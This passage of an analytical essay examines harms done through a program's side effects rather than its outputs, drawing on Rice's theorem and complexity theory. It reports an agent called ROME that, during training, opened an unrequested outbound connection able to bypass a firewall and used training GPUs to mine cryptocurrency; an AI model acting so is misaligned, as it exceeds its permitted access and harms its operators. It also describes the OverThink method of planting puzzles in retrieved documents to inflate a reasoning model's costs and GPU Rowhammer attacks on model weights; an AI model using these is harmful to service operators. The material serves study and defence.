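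McDonald and Bar Or summarise an attack by Xinyao Zheng and colleagues that is a cleaner example of harm through timing alone. Some services store their work on one prompt and reuse it when a similar prompt arrives, which makes the second response faster. Someone who sends trial prompts and times the responses can therefore find out what other customers have been asking. Without the shared store, the service would return the same answers more slowly, so the harm is intensional however one defines the program's output.

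### More computation for the same answer

Reasoning models are language models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. The developer of an application pays for the tokens in these steps, but providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not show them to users. *OverThink* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) found that an outsider can cause a model to produce many more reasoning tokens without making its answer worse.

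The outsider needs no access to the model. Many applications have a model read web pages or other documents before it answers a question. Kumar and colleagues placed an unrelated puzzle in such a document. The model worked on the puzzle at length, then answered the user's question correctly without mentioning the puzzle. On questions from SQuAD, a standard reading-comprehension dataset, the added puzzle raised the number of reasoning tokens by up to 46 times.

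It is hard to predict from a puzzle how much a model's answer will cost. Three models used an average of 8,923 reasoning tokens on problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, but 21,080 on a Sudoku. At the price Kumar and colleagues quote for GPT-5.5 Pro, $270 per million output tokens, 20,000 needless tokens would add $5.40 to the cost of a single question. The user usually pays a flat fee or nothing, so whoever runs the application bears the loss.

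A judge of outputs, like the one in Melo and colleagues' definition of alignment, would not detect the harm, because the attack is designed to leave the answer acceptable. The same-function test must compare two programs that read the same document with the puzzle in it, since comparing a clean document with a doctored one would only show that the program behaves differently on different inputs. A model that ignored the puzzle and gave the same answer would compute the same function from questions and documents to answers with far less computation, so the harm is intensional.

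The definitions in *OverThink* complicate this a little. Kumar and colleagues describe a model as mapping a question q and a document z to a pair,

(reasoning tokens, answer tokens),

and the attacker looks for a document that makes the first part as long as possible while the second stays about the same. If both parts are output, a model that ignores the puzzle returns a different pair and so computes a different function, and the harm becomes extensional. This is much like adding a step count to a program's output, and Rice's theorem gains as little from it, since one can check a limit on reasoning tokens for a given input by running the model until it finishes reasoning or passes the limit.

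In practice, an equivalent model that uses less compute is hard to find. An application can cap the number of reasoning tokens, but a model that reaches the cap may return an incomplete answer or none, in which case it no longer computes the same function. Kumar and colleagues tested existing defences and found them largely ineffective or harmful to the model's performance.

Kumar and colleagues measured the increase in tokens on commercial models, and the added cost can be calculated from the price list. They also expect such attacks to delay other customers' requests and to increase energy use and carbon emissions. This is plausible, since reasoning tokens take time and power to produce, but it is a projection about attacks on a larger scale than they tested.

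### Bits flipped in memory

A program can also damage data that it never writes to. A computer's main memory stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell, and the cells lie in rows. The charge leaks slowly, so the memory controller keeps refreshing every row. If a program repeatedly opens one row to read it between two refreshes, cells in the neighbouring rows lose charge faster, and some of their bits can flip. Yoongu Kim and colleagues described this effect, now known as Rowhammer, in 2014. Newer memory is often more fragile. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) collects figures from earlier tests, in which the number of times a program has to open a row before a bit flips in a neighbouring row fell from 139,000 in one generation of memory chips to 10,000 in the next.

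Those tests concerned the memory of ordinary processors. AI models mostly run on graphics processors, or GPUs, which have a different kind of memory. Lin and colleagues were the first to flip bits in it, using an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation card that cloud companies also rent out. The card refreshes its memory about every 22 milliseconds, and reaching a row takes several times as long as on an ordinary processor, so a simple program can't read fast enough to flip bits. Lin and colleagues overcame this by using many of the card's threads in parallel. They flipped eight bits across the four memory banks they tested, with at least one in each bank.

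Eight flipped bits are a tiny fraction of a card's 48 gigabytes of memory, but even one can be enough to do harm. Neural networks store their weights as numbers with an exponent, much like scientific notation. In the 16-bit format that Lin and colleagues attacked, flipping the top bit of the exponent turns a weight of 0.25 into 16,384. In their tests on five well-known image-recognition networks, a single flipped bit lowered accuracy by 56% to 80%.

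The experiment had two conditions that limit the threat. The attacker's program and the victim's data must share the same memory, which happens when customers take turns on a rented GPU. Lin and colleagues had also switched off error correction, which stores extra bits to detect and repair small errors and is the main defence NVIDIA recommends. *GPUThor* (2026) reports up to 23,500 times as many flipped bits as earlier attacks on GPUs, and shows that error correction does not make these cards secure. According to *GPUThor*, other attacks since 2025 have used flipped bits on a GPU to take control of the whole system. Researchers demonstrated all of these attacks on real hardware, which establishes that the damage is possible but not that criminals are doing it.

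Rowhammer is the clearest case here of a harm that passes the same-function test, because reading a row of memory and discarding its contents does not change what a program returns. An attacker could therefore add the damaging reads to any program, so on a vulnerable card every computable function has programs that are dangerous to run. Testing such a program's answers would not reveal the reads, and deleting them would leave a harmless program that computes the same function.

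The damage eventually shows up in the outputs of the victim's program, rather than those of the program that caused it. The code of the victim's image classifier is unchanged, but the machine no longer returns what that code computes with its original weights. This is also a problem for anyone who proves something about a program and expects the proof to hold for the machine running it.

### Power swings in AI training

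Ordinary AI training can cause power swings without an attacker. Developers train a large model on tens of thousands of GPUs, which all calculate for a while, stop to exchange results, and then start calculating again. The GPUs draw close to their maximum power while calculating and not much more than idle power while exchanging results. *EasyRider* (2026) puts the drop at 80% for NVIDIA's H100, within milliseconds. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so when 50,000 of them pause together, demand falls by 28 megawatts.

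Engineers at Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA recorded such swings in a full-scale training job (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025, *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*). The frequency of the swings matters as well as their size. Parts of the power grid have natural frequencies at which they oscillate, and a load that rises and falls at one of these can build up a large oscillation. Most of the variation in the recorded job was between 0.2 and 3 cycles per second.

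Choukse and colleagues list the frequencies at which the grid is sensitive. Regions joined by long transmission lines can oscillate against each other below one cycle per second, and neighbouring power stations can do so between about 1 and 2.5. The shafts that join turbines to generators twist at 7 cycles per second and above, and prolonged twisting can wear them out or break them. The paper describes the measured power swings as close to the resonances of both shafts and long lines, but by its own list the swings overlap only with the slower oscillations, not with those of the shafts. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) notes that some training loads also fluctuate 5 to 30 times a second during the calculating phase, which does reach the range of the shafts.

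The power swings are well documented, but damage from them is so far only projected. Choukse and colleagues write that the problem is "not theoretical" and that utilities have recorded its effects, but the source they cite is from 2019, and the data centre industry first noticed the erratic power use of AI training in 2023, according to Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026). The one incident Choukse and colleagues describe in detail was caused by an unstable generating unit in Florida, not by computing. In January 2019 the unit drove an oscillation of about 200 megawatts, which caused no serious disruption but stopped only when the unit was taken off the grid. The incident does show how a single source can keep a whole network oscillating, and the largest training jobs could produce swings of a similar size.

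Later studies mostly analyse what could happen. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* uses a recorded load to study how slow swings could set generators oscillating against each other. In *Limiting the Impact of AI Data Centers on Fatigue Life*, Hossain, Chaudhuri and Sinha (2026) study how the swings could shorten the life of turbines by twisting their shafts and making their blades vibrate.

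Regulators already treat the risk as present. In May 2026 the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees the reliability of the grid, sent utilities and grid operators an alert. NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026) lists seven actions, including better models of how data centres draw power and instruments to record what they do during a disturbance. Companies had to report on their progress but face no penalty for leaving the actions undone. According to NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026), NERC issued the alert because it had observed customers suddenly reducing their demand and "significant oscillations" that left little time to respond. These observations are evidence of trouble on the grid, but the alert covers cryptocurrency mining and ordinary data centres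 as well as AI training, so it doesn't show that training caused the oscillations.

In the largest incident of 2026, 3.8 gigawatts of load dropped off the grid on 22 July when data centres in Northern Virginia disconnected, as Howland (2026) reported in *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements*. PJM, the regional grid operator, called it the largest such event in its history. The sites caused the problem by disconnecting, rather than by drawing power that rose and fell with the rhythm of training. Patel (2026) reported in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* that NERC and PJM sent separate proposals to the federal energy regulator in November.

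Several teams have in effect run the same-function test on power swings. Choukse and colleagues built Firefly, a program that monitors each GPU and runs pointless matrix multiplications whenever the real work pauses. Training still produces the same model, but power use stays high throughout. Firefly slowed training by less than 5%. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) reports that a similar program eliminated the training-related pulses from a cluster spread over a whole region. The swings are therefore intensional, because training computes the same function with or without the extra program, but demand rises and falls only without it.

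The remedy has a side effect of its own, because it uses extra energy. NVIDIA's newer GB200 chips can keep their power above a set floor without extra software. In a simulation by Choukse and colleagues, setting the floor at 90% of the chip's rated power increased the job's energy use by 10.5%. The floor hides the pattern of useful work by adding useless work, much as Lampson proposed in 1973 when he suggested adding needless disk accesses to hide a program's real activity.

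Batteries avoid most of that waste. *EasyRider* describes a power supply for a rack of servers that stores and releases energy, so that an 80% drop in the rack's power draw reaches the grid as a gradual change over tens of seconds. The program still runs exactly the same steps, but it no longer harms the grid. Whether a training program strains the grid therefore depends on the equipment between the computer and the grid as well as on the program's text, function and sequence of steps, so the same-function test has to hold that equipment fixed.

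The harm is also specific to one use of AI. Uptime Institute notes that inference, or running a finished model to answer questions, doesn't produce similar patterns.

### An agent that mined cryptocurrency

*Let It Flow*, a 2025 report by the developers of an AI agent called ROME, describes a case that involves both outputs and side effects. The team trained ROME by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions and training strengthens those that earn a reward. A firewall at Alibaba Cloud reported a burst of security violations from the training servers. Some of the traffic consisted of attempts to reach the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining.

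The developers first suspected a wrong setting or an intruder. But the violations continued, and when they compared the firewall's timestamps with their training records, they found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code. In one case the agent had opened a connection from a server to an outside computer that could have let someone bypass the firewall. It had also used GPUs meant for training to mine cryptocurrency. It had not been asked to do either in any of its tasks. This is the developers' own account of their records.

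The developers call these actions "instrumental side effects", meaning that nobody asked for them. They count as outputs here because the agent acted by issuing commands. Any other agent that computed the same function would issue the same commands in the same situations and start the same mining. By the same-function test, harm of this kind is therefore extensional, unlike the harm in the earlier cases. An output-based definition of safety covers it, and the developers noticed it by monitoring outputs.

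*Let It Flow* gives no figure for the electricity used, but the agent's commands did not determine the amount. A more efficient mining program could have returned the same results with less power, and the agent could have used more or less computation to arrive at the same commands. So the unauthorised use of the hardware was a harm done through outputs, while the power it drew was a side effect.

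Running a program can do harm even if the program sends nothing over the network. Cryptocurrency mining is a search for numbers that pass a certain mathematical test, and a miner earns money only by sending such a number to the cryptocurrency's network. An agent could run the same search within its own computation and discard the numbers. It would earn nothing and a firewall would detect nothing, but the search would tie up the same GPUs and use just as much electricity.

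## Harm located inside the computation

The harms described so far all affect something outside the program. A leaked secret needs an observer, and hidden cryptocurrency mining ties up hardware and draws power. Harm could also occur inside the computation if a program, while working out an answer, simulates a being in such detail that the being can suffer. If such a simulation is possible, the suffering is a harm even if the program deletes the simulation and returns only the answer. It is also a side effect in the sense used here, because it is not part of the function the program computes.

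### Mind crime

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this "mind crime" in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In Bostrom's account, an AI could create conscious beings within its own computation and mistreat them. For example, it might simulate human minds to learn about human psychology and delete them once it had learned enough. Arbital's *Mindcrime*, an entry in an online encyclopedia about AI alignment, adds a case in which the conscious being is a component of the AI. The most efficient way to allocate memory might be a subprogram reflective enough to be a person, and one AI could contain many such subprograms.

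Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Nonperson Predicates*, explained why an AI might create and destroy people inside its computation without anyone intending it. An AI that deals with people will look for accurate models of them. Astronomers learned to predict the planets' positions very accurately by modelling their motion moment by moment, and the most accurate model of a person may likewise be a simulation detailed enough to be a person. An AI that tried out millions of such models would end a life each time it discarded one.

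### A test that never clears a person

Yudkowsky proposed a safeguard called a "nonperson predicate", a test that returns 1 for every person and either 0 or 1 for anything else. If the test returns 0 for a program, the program is not a person and is safe to run in that respect. A result of 1 does not settle whether it is a person.

Logicians would call such a test sound but incomplete, because every program it clears is harmless but it may fail to clear some harmless programs. Rice's theorem does not rule out such tests, even for extensional properties, because it concerns only algorithms that answer correctly for every program. A test that always returns 1 is sound but useless, and Yudkowsky admitted he had no nontrivial one.

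We can easily write a slightly better test if we assume that no computation of a thousand elementary steps or fewer can contain a person. The test runs a program on its input for a thousand steps, returns 0 if the program halts in that time, and returns 1 otherwise. But we can't use computability theory to determine whether the assumption is true. Yudkowsky raised the same difficulty when he asked whether a human mind is the simplest mind that can be sentient.

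Several sound tests can be combined, since a 0 from any one of them is enough to clear a program. But according to an entry on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, the tests must also clear some complex programs, including acceptable models of humans. An AI that could run only trivial programs would be useless. Running the tests must also not create anyone. In a comment under the essay, Yudkowsky wrote that an AI working on this problem would have to understand consciousness "without ever simulating anything conscious". According to the LessWrong entry, he became pessimistic about finding a suitable predicate in time.

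Many animals presumably suffer without being persons, so a test for persons could miss some suffering. *Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness* (2024) treats consciousness as necessary for sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. If that is right, a test that clears only programs without consciousness will not clear any program that suffers.

### Suffering that leaves the output unchanged

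Consider a program that simulates a suffering being, throws the result away and then runs merge sort. It computes the same function as merge sort alone. If hidden suffering is possible at all, the first program causes it and the second presumably does not. By the same-function test, the harm is therefore intensional. (Rice's proof also hides an arbitrary computation inside a program, and here that computation might itself be the harm.)

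This reasoning assumes that experience depends on what happens inside a system as well as on its outward behavior. Some researchers think a scientific theory of consciousness can't make experience depend on internal wiring.

### The unfolding argument

*The Unfolding Argument* (Doerig, Schurger and colleagues, 2019) criticizes theories that identify consciousness with how a system's parts affect one another. The best known is integrated information theory, which gives every physical system a number called Φ (phi). Roughly, Φ measures how much causal influence on itself a system loses when it is cut into parts where the cut does the least damage. According to the theory, a system is conscious only if its Φ is above zero.

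In a recurrent network the connections form loops, so a unit can affect its own later activity. In a feed-forward network signals travel in only one direction, and integrated information (Φ) is zero. But you can "unfold" a recurrent network into a feed-forward one by copying its units for each time step and connecting each copy to the next. The feed-forward network gives the same outputs for as many steps as there are copies. He, Wu and colleagues (2026) worked out a small example exactly in *The price of knowing how a network computes*. A recurrent network of four units and a feed-forward chain respond to their inputs with the same probabilities after two steps, but Φ is 0.28 bits in the recurrent network and zero in the chain.

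Doerig and colleagues argue from four premises. First, science relies on physical measurements, and measurements of consciousness rest on people's reports. Second, every recurrent network has a feed-forward equivalent. Third, an experiment can tell the two networks apart only by measuring their internal workings. Fourth, researchers can't use brain activity as a sign of consciousness from the start, because they are still trying to find out how brain activity and consciousness are connected. If a theory implies that the feed-forward network may be conscious, it is false by its own standard. If it implies that the network is not conscious, no experiment can support that claim, and Doerig and colleagues place the theory outside science.

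An unfolded network matches the original only for a limited number of steps, so the two need not compute the same function. A second construction by Doerig and colleagues avoids this problem. It inserts a recurrent device with a high Φ into a feed-forward network, then adds a feed-forward part that undoes the device's effect. The outputs stay the same, while Φ can be as high as one likes. With a carefully chosen device, the network could report seeing a cat while, according to the theory, it experiences the smell of ham. The construction closely resembles adding a hidden simulation to merge sort.

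### Replies to the argument

Defenders of integrated information theory accept that systems can behave alike but differ in consciousness. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) describes consciousness as a matter of "being" rather than "doing". On this view, nobody can tell from a system's functions alone whether it is conscious.

Usher, Negro and colleagues (2023) reply in *When philosophical nuance matters* that if the unfolding argument rules out theories based on wiring, it also rules out theories based on algorithms, including those that Doerig and colleagues favour. This is because behaviour determines neither a system's wiring nor its algorithm. Their simplest example is Blockhead, the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary robot, which answers every question as a person would by looking up the reply in an enormous table.

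One of these is global workspace theory, on which information becomes conscious when the brain makes it widely available to its specialised parts. Defenders of the unfolding argument answer that a lookup table for a global workspace also counts as one, if the workspace is defined by its function. Usher and colleagues object that the table and the workspace are different algorithms that share only their behaviour. This objection seems right. Doerig and colleagues want to describe consciousness "in terms of what it does, and not how it does it", but as with AI safety, "what it does" can mean either the outputs or the process that leads to them.

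Usher and colleagues also reject the restriction on evidence. They say researchers could, for example, disrupt recurrent activity in their own brains with magnetic pulses and notice whether their experience changes. Herzog, Schurger and Doerig had already answered a similar appeal in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument* (2022). They argue that if integrated information theory is true, consciousness has no connection with anything measurable, and nobody can trust reports of experience. But the theory bases its axioms on such reports.

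Experiments on human brains may still favour one theory over another, but they provide little evidence about software. Usher and colleagues recommend testing theories on humans rather than on systems that differ considerably from us. Looking inside an artificial network doesn't show whether it is conscious either. In the example from He and colleagues, noisy recordings of a single internal unit identify the network, giving odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the recurrent one after about 17 trials.

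Hoel (2025), in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, extends the unfolding argument from networks to programs. Every computable function has a shortest program. If a theory of consciousness gives a different verdict on another program for the same function, Hoel counts the theory as falsified, because the outward evidence about the two programs is identical. If the verdict is always the same, it depends only on the function, and Hoel calls the theory trivial, because no test of behaviour could contradict it. Hoel exempts theories that require continual learning, and concludes that today's language models, which don't learn continually, are not conscious.

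Consciousness is an extensional property in the theories Hoel calls trivial and an intensional one in the theories Hoel counts as falsified. Rice's theorem could apply to the trivial theories. But treating two equivalent programs differently falsifies a theory only if behaviour is the only evidence of consciousness, and Usher and colleagues deny that it is.

### What Rice's theorem says on each view

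*From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) sorts theories of consciousness by the level of description on which experience is supposed to depend. Whether Rice's theorem applies also depends on that level.

Behaviourists hold that experience depends only on a system's inputs and outputs. If they apply this to the whole program, consciousness is extensional, and by Rice's theorem it is undecidable as long as some computable functions count as conscious and others do not. But hidden suffering is then impossible, because a program that simulates a being and then sorts a list is no more conscious than merge sort. A behaviourist could instead consider how the simulated being responds to its simulated surroundings. Those responses are intermediate steps of the program, not outputs, so the harm is intensional again.

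Computational functionalists hold that experience depends on the algorithm. On this view, two programs that sort the same lists by different methods could in principle differ in consciousness, so Rice's theorem does not apply directly. Whether consciousness is a decidable property of programs depends on which algorithms count as conscious.

An intensional criterion can be easy to check even if no experiment can test it. On one crude theory, for example, a network is conscious exactly when its connections contain a loop. The unfolding argument counts against this theory because a network's behaviour is not evidence of whether it has a loop. But an algorithm can decide whether any finite network has a loop by following its connections. Undecidability limits how a precisely stated criterion can be applied, which is a separate problem from finding evidence for the theory.

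According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on the physical machine. In an example from Chandaria and colleagues, Φ, the theory's measure of integrated information, is 391 for a network of four units and below 6 for a 117-unit computer built to produce the same outputs. *What we are is more than what we do* adds that an ordinary computer as a whole would probably not form a single causal entity, whatever software it ran. However, a silicon brain with a causal structure very similar to a natural brain's would be conscious. If so, suffering is a property of programs only once we specify the machine. On an ordinary computer, no program would then make the machine as a whole conscious, so the property is trivial and an algorithm can decide it by always answering no.

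### An attempt to prove undecidability

Prok (2016) argues in *Life, The Mind, and Everything* that no formal theory can decide which programs are conscious. Prok states Rice's theorem in the same loose form as Alfonseca and colleagues, but also gives a separate argument by self-reference, which doesn't need the property to be extensional.

Suppose a detector always halts and correctly determines whether a given program will be conscious when run on a given input. Prok builds a program that applies the detector to the program's own text. If the detector outputs "not conscious", the program runs a conscious routine. If the detector outputs "conscious", the program loops forever without being conscious. The detector seems to be wrong in both cases.

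Prok notes in a footnote that the detector may itself be conscious. The answer "conscious" would then be correct, because the program ran the detector. The argument therefore shows at most that any perfect detector would have to be conscious. It also assumes that some routine is conscious whenever it runs, and that an empty loop is not conscious.

The same reasoning, applied to suffering instead of consciousness, would imply that a perfect detector of suffering must sometimes cause suffering when it runs. Yudkowsky wanted to avoid this danger. The reasoning doesn't rule out a nonperson predicate, though, because such a predicate can leave a program uncleared and so need not be perfect.

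Rice's theorem and its relatives apply only to a precisely defined set of programs, so applying them to suffering requires a formal definition of which programs suffer. *AI Consciousness is Inevitable* (2024) proposes one, which defines pain and suffering by the internal architecture of a formal model of a machine, but researchers do not agree on a definition. Chandaria and colleagues built a statistical model that combines competing theories of consciousness with evidence about a system. Their estimate of the probability that current language models are conscious ranged from below 0.01 to about 0.8, depending on the assumptions they entered, and they warn against reading even that as an established range. Without an agreed formal definition of suffering, no theorem yet settles whether suffering inside a computation is decidable.

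## The view that undecidability extends to how programs run

Suffering has no agreed formal definition, but running time and memory do, so we can prove theorems about them. Several theorems extend Rice's argument from the function a program computes to the resources it uses. Someone who relies on these theorems can accept that programs do harm through side effects and still hold that no algorithm recognises all the harmful programs. The theorems' conditions determine how much of that harm they cover.

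### Blum's axioms

The theorems apply to any complexity measure that satisfies Manuel Blum's two axioms, which Fox adapts to define complexity. The axioms require that Φₑ(x), the complexity of running program e on input x, be defined exactly when e halts on x, and that an algorithm can decide, for any e, x and m, whether Φₑ(x) = m.

The number of steps satisfies both axioms. A measure that assigns zero to every halting run satisfies only the axiom about halting, because an algorithm that decided whether the measure's value is zero would decide the halting problem.

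Energy also qualifies if we fix a hardware model in which each step uses a positive whole number of units. We can check whether a run uses exactly m units by simulating it for m + 1 steps. If it has not halted by then, it has used more than m units. If some steps used no energy, a program could take such steps forever, and the simulation might never settle the question.

The axioms also give a way to classify functions. The class for polynomial time, for example, contains every function that some program computes in polynomial time. Baldan and colleagues point out that such classes do not help here, because "computes a function in this class" is an extensional property of programs. A sorting program that takes exponential time on every list still has this property for the polynomial-time class, since merge sort computes the same function quickly. Rice's theorem covers the property, but the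 property describes how hard the task is, not how the program does it.

### Complexity cliques

Andrea Asperti's 2008 paper *The intensional content of Rice's theorem* therefore classifies programs instead of functions. Two programs a and b are similar if they compute the same function and their costs differ by at most a constant factor. This means that there are positive constants c and C such that

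c · Φ_b(x) ≤ Φ_a(x) ≤ C · Φ_b(x)

for all but finitely many of the inputs on which the programs halt. A complexity clique is a set of programs that, with any member, contains every program similar to it.

Every extensional set is a clique, since similar programs compute the same function. But some cliques are not extensional. The programs that run in polynomial time form a clique, because multiplying a polynomial by a constant gives another polynomial. This clique contains merge sort but not the sorting program that wastes exponential time, though both compute the same function.

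The programs that finish on every list of 1,000 numbers within 200,000 steps do not form a clique. Merge sort with a million idle steps added at the start is similar to plain merge sort, but it exceeds the limit.

### Rice's proof with the costs counted

Asperti's version of Rice's theorem is that every decidable complexity clique is trivial. It needs two assumptions about the programming system, which Baldan and colleagues restate.

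One requirement is that an algorithm can take a program with two inputs and a value for one of them, and write a new program with that value built in. The new program must return the same results, and it must use the same computational resources up to a constant factor.

The other concerns composition. An algorithm must be able to join programs i and j into a single program that runs j and passes the result to i, at a cost that is, up to a constant factor,

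Φ_i(φ_j(x)) + Φ_j(x).

For memory, it is more natural to take the larger of the amounts the two stages use than to add them, because the second stage can reuse the first stage's space. The choice doesn't affect the theorem, since the sum is at most twice the larger amount.

Suppose an algorithm D decides a non-trivial clique P. As in Rice's proof, we assume that *loop*, which never halts, lacks P. If it has P, we use "not P" instead, which is also a clique. The program b has P, and the program t runs a on i and then runs b on t's own input x.

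If a never halts on i, then t never halts either. Its function and cost are undefined on every input, like those of *loop*, so t is similar to *loop* and lacks P.

If a halts on i, let T be the number of steps t takes before it starts to run b. Then t computes the same function as b, and

Φ_b(x) ≤ Φ_t(x) = T + Φ_b(x) ≤ (T + 1) · Φ_b(x),

because every run of b takes at least one step. The number T is the same for every x, so T + 1 is a constant factor and t is similar to b. It follows that t has P. The answer D gives for t therefore settles whether a halts on i, which is impossible.

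The inequality is the only new step. In Rice's proof, the time spent on a did not matter because the property did not depend on time. Here the property does, but the hidden computation takes equally long on every input, so its share of the running time shrinks as the inputs grow. If it takes a million steps, that is far more than merge sort needs for 1,000 numbers. For ten million numbers, merge sort can need more than 220 million comparisons, and the extra million steps add less than half a per cent.

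### Polynomial running time

It follows that no algorithm decides whether a program runs in polynomial time. Asperti also showed that this property is not even semi-decidable, a consequence of the more general result that every semi-decidable clique is extensional.

A direct construction shows why no search can confirm polynomial running time. Given a program a and an input i, we can write a program u that, on any input of length n, simulates a on i for n steps. If a is still running after those steps, u returns 0 immediately. If a has halted, u counts to 2ⁿ before returning 0.

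If a never halts on i, then u runs in polynomial time. If a halts after k steps, u takes more than 2ⁿ steps on every input of length k or more. So an algorithm that could always confirm polynomial running time could also confirm every case in which a never halts on i. Running a on i confirms every case in which it halts, so doing both in parallel would decide the halting problem.

Program u always halts and returns 0, whatever a does. A verifier could be given the exact function u computes and still be unable to determine whether u's running time grows exponentially. Knowing what a program computes therefore does not by itself make its intensional properties easy to decide.

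### How finely to compare programs

*Computability in the Lattice of Equivalence Relations* (Moyen and Simonsen, 2017) describes Rice's and Asperti's theorems as statements about equivalence relations, which sort programs into classes. Each theorem is about properties that, for every class, hold for all of its programs or none of them. In Rice's theorem, a class contains all the programs that compute the same function, while Asperti's theorem divides those programs further by their computational complexity.

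More properties respect a finer equivalence relation, so a theorem of this kind would cover more of them. The theorem fails for the finest relation, under which each program is equivalent only to itself, because every property respects that relation, including easily decidable ones such as having an even number of states. It also fails for the coarser relation under which programs are equivalent when they compute the same function in exactly the same number of steps, because halting within seven steps on input 0 respects that relation and is decidable.

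Moyen and Simonsen also give a simple reason to expect undecidability for properties that Rice's theorem doesn't cover. Every set of programs is a property, so there are uncountably many properties but only countably many algorithms. Most properties are therefore undecidable. But the counting argument doesn't identify any of them, and the properties people care about could all be exceptions.

In 2019 Moyen and Simonsen relaxed a different part of the theorem, the requirement that a property respect the relation everywhere. They proved that a property is undecidable if it contains all of one class and none of another. They call a property that contains at least one whole class partially extensional.

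Baldan and colleagues apply the relaxed condition to the property that a program halts when given its own text as input. This property is not extensional. A program can be written to halt only on its own text, and a copy with an idle instruction added computes the same function but never halts on its own text, which is different. The property is still undecidable, because every program that halts on all inputs has it and every program that halts on no input lacks it.

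The proof of the relaxed theorem needs a program that behaves either like b, whose whole class has the property, or like some program c, whose whole class lacks it. Rice's construction, which uses *loop* in place of c, does not prove the theorem because a partially extensional property may hold for some programs that never halt and not for others.

For any program p, let s be a program that first runs p on input 0. If p returns 0, s then behaves like b. If p returns 1, s then behaves like c. Otherwise, s runs forever. An algorithm that decided the property would return yes for s whenever p returns 0, and no whenever p returns 1.

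No algorithm can answer yes for every program that returns 0 and no for every program that returns 1, even if it may give either answer for all other programs. For any proposed algorithm, a program q can run the algorithm on q's own text, then return 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. The algorithm is wrong about q in both cases.

Moyen and Simonsen call a collection of such switches, one for every pair of programs, an intricated switching family. The theorem applies to any relation that has one. Baldan and colleagues proved the converse, that if every property that contains one class and misses another is undecidable, then the relation has an intricated switching family. This kind of theorem therefore holds for exactly the relations that have such a family.

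### Beyond cost

Two programs that compute the same function can differ in more than the resources they use. In *A Rice's Theorem for Abstract Semantics*, Baldan, Ranzato and Zhang (2021) generalised Asperti's argument to other features of a run, and Baldan and colleagues gave the full account a year later.

In their definition, an abstract semantics consists of a function πₐ for each program a, which describes the program in some respect, and a rule for when two descriptions count as the same. If πₐ is the function the program computes and the rule is equality, the result is Rice's setting. If πₐ gives both the output and the resource use, and resource use counts as the same when it differs by at most a constant factor, the result is Asperti's setting.

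They impose two conditions on the semantics. One is the strong parameter-fixing property, which they call the strong smn property. It concerns a program that has to compute one of its own parameters. Given programs a and b and a value v, an algorithm must be able to write a program that runs b on v and then runs a with b's result as a fixed first input. The description of this new program must count as the same as the description of a when that result is supplied directly. Running b on v does not affect the description if costs count only up to a constant factor, since that work is the same for every input to the new program.

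The semantics must also have a fair universal program, which is an interpreter that can run any program while keeping its semantic description the same. For running time, the interpreter may slow a program down by a factor that depends on the program, but that factor can't grow with the input. Baldan and colleagues report that Turing machines with several tapes seem not to have such an interpreter. They say that single-tape machines do, but they call this folklore and have no proof to cite.

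Their Theorem 4.3 is that, for any semantics that meets both conditions, a property is undecidable if it contains every program in one class and none in another. They prove it by self-reference, first showing that every computable transformation of programs leaves at least one program's description unchanged. Now suppose an algorithm decides such a property A. Let x₁ be a program whose whole class has A, and x₀ one whose whole class lacks it. The transformation that replaces every program that has A with x₀, and every other program with x₁, is then computable, so some program is equivalent to its own replacement. If that program has A, it is equivalent to x₀, which is a contradiction because no program equivalent to x₀ has A. If it lacks A, it is equivalent to x₁, which is a contradiction because every program equivalent to x₁ has A.

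In the self-referential proof of Rice's theorem, the time a program spends examining its own text does not matter. Here it could matter, but the two conditions prevent that. The supposed algorithm runs on one fixed text, so it adds a fixed amount of time, and a fair interpreter slows the imitation by at most a constant factor.

A practical consequence of the result about transformations is that no tool can change the growth rate of every program's running time, even if it may also change what the programs compute. But the exception may be uninteresting. For example, a tool that adds idle steps to every program doesn't change the growth rate for a program that never halts, because such a program has no running time to change.

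Baldan and colleagues also have a version that needs no interpreter. It requires instead that the description still work under two ordinary programming steps, adding an unused variable and choosing between two programs with an if-statement. They apply this version to the values that variables take during a run of very simple programs. These programs can set a variable to zero, copy one variable to another with or without adding one, and test whether a variable equals another variable or a fixed number. Even then, no algorithm can decide whether a given non-trivial relation between the variables holds at a given point, or whether any input brings the run to that point. So if the harm lies in executing a certain line, such as the start of a loop that hammers memory, no algorithm can decide whether the program ever reaches that line.

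### Three questions about sorting

Baldan and colleagues illustrate Theorem 4.3 with the two sorting programs from the first section. On a list of n numbers, merge sort takes time proportional to n log n. Insertion sort takes time proportional to n² in the worst case. They show that no algorithm can decide any of the following:

- whether a program sorts its input in time proportional to n log n
- whether a program, whatever it computes, takes at most on the order of n log n steps
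- whether a program, whatever it computes, takes at least on the order of n log n steps

For the question about fast sorting, every program similar to merge sort has the property and every program similar to insertion sort lacks it, so the theorem applies. The same two programs work for the upper bound, this time with a relation that compares only costs. For the lower bound, the class inside the property is that of insertion sort, and the class outside it is that of programs that take constant time. (Merge sort would be a safer choice than insertion sort, which beats the bound on lists that are already in order.)

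However, the question about fast sorting needs a different machine from the single-tape Turing machine, which they suggest because it has a fair interpreter. A single-tape machine cannot sort in time proportional to n log n. If the largest numbers are at the left end of the list and the smallest at the right, the machine has to carry them past each other one cell at a time, which takes on the order of n² steps or more. Since no program on such a machine sorts that fast, an algorithm can decide the question by always answering no.

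This slip is easy to fix. A computer that can jump to any memory address can sort in time proportional to n log n, and the reduction from the halting problem also works there because it needs no fair interpreter. But the slip shows that a property can be undecidable on one kind of machine and trivial on another.

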